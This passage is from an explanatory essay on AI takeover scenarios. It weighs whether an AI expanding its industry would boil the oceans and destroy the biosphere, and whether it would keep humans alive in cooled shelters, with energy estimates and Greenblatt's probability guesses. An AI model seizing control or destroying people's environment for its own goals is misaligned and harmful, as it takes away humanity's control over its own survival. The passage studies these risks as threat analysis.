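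But one of Yudkowsky's readers objected that an AI could invent equally unlikely beings that wanted it to do the opposite. It could also satisfy many of the friendly beings without a livable Earth. A scientist studying humanity might want brain scans and simulations, and an alien buyer might accept people in storage. Another commenter, writing as a future AI, said it would rather simulate the humans of 1999. Information is a good reason for an AI to study people and other life on Earth before destroying them, but a much weaker reason to keep the planet cool afterward.

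### Moving people out of the heat

People could survive a hot Earth if the AI moved them or put them in cooled shelters. Greenblatt expects that an AI with extremely weak motives might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping humans alive indoors. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, pause while it moved people into them, then resume expanding.

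Running the shelters would take little energy by the AI's standards. Suppose each of 8 billion people used 10 kilowatts, about four times today's average and perhaps enough to grow their food under lamps. On the ideal 500 K Earth, keeping them at 22 °C with heat pumps at a third of the theoretical maximum efficiency would bring total power use to about 250 terawatts, less than 0.02% of the planet's heat budget. This doesn't count heat that leaked in through the walls. Shelters in orbit could avoid the heat pumps. The AI would lose more during the month or so needed to build the shelters and move everyone than it ever would by running them.

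By the earlier figures, a patient AI willing to give up a ten-billionth of its resources could accept a month's delay to shelter everyone, but not a year's delay to keep Earth livable. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough about human survival to give up more than a ten-billionth of its resources for it at about 35%, leaving aside anything it might gain by trade. He also raised his estimate of the chance that rapid industrial growth would kill most people after an AI takeover, from about 25% to 35%. Both estimates are guesses about AIs that don't exist yet.
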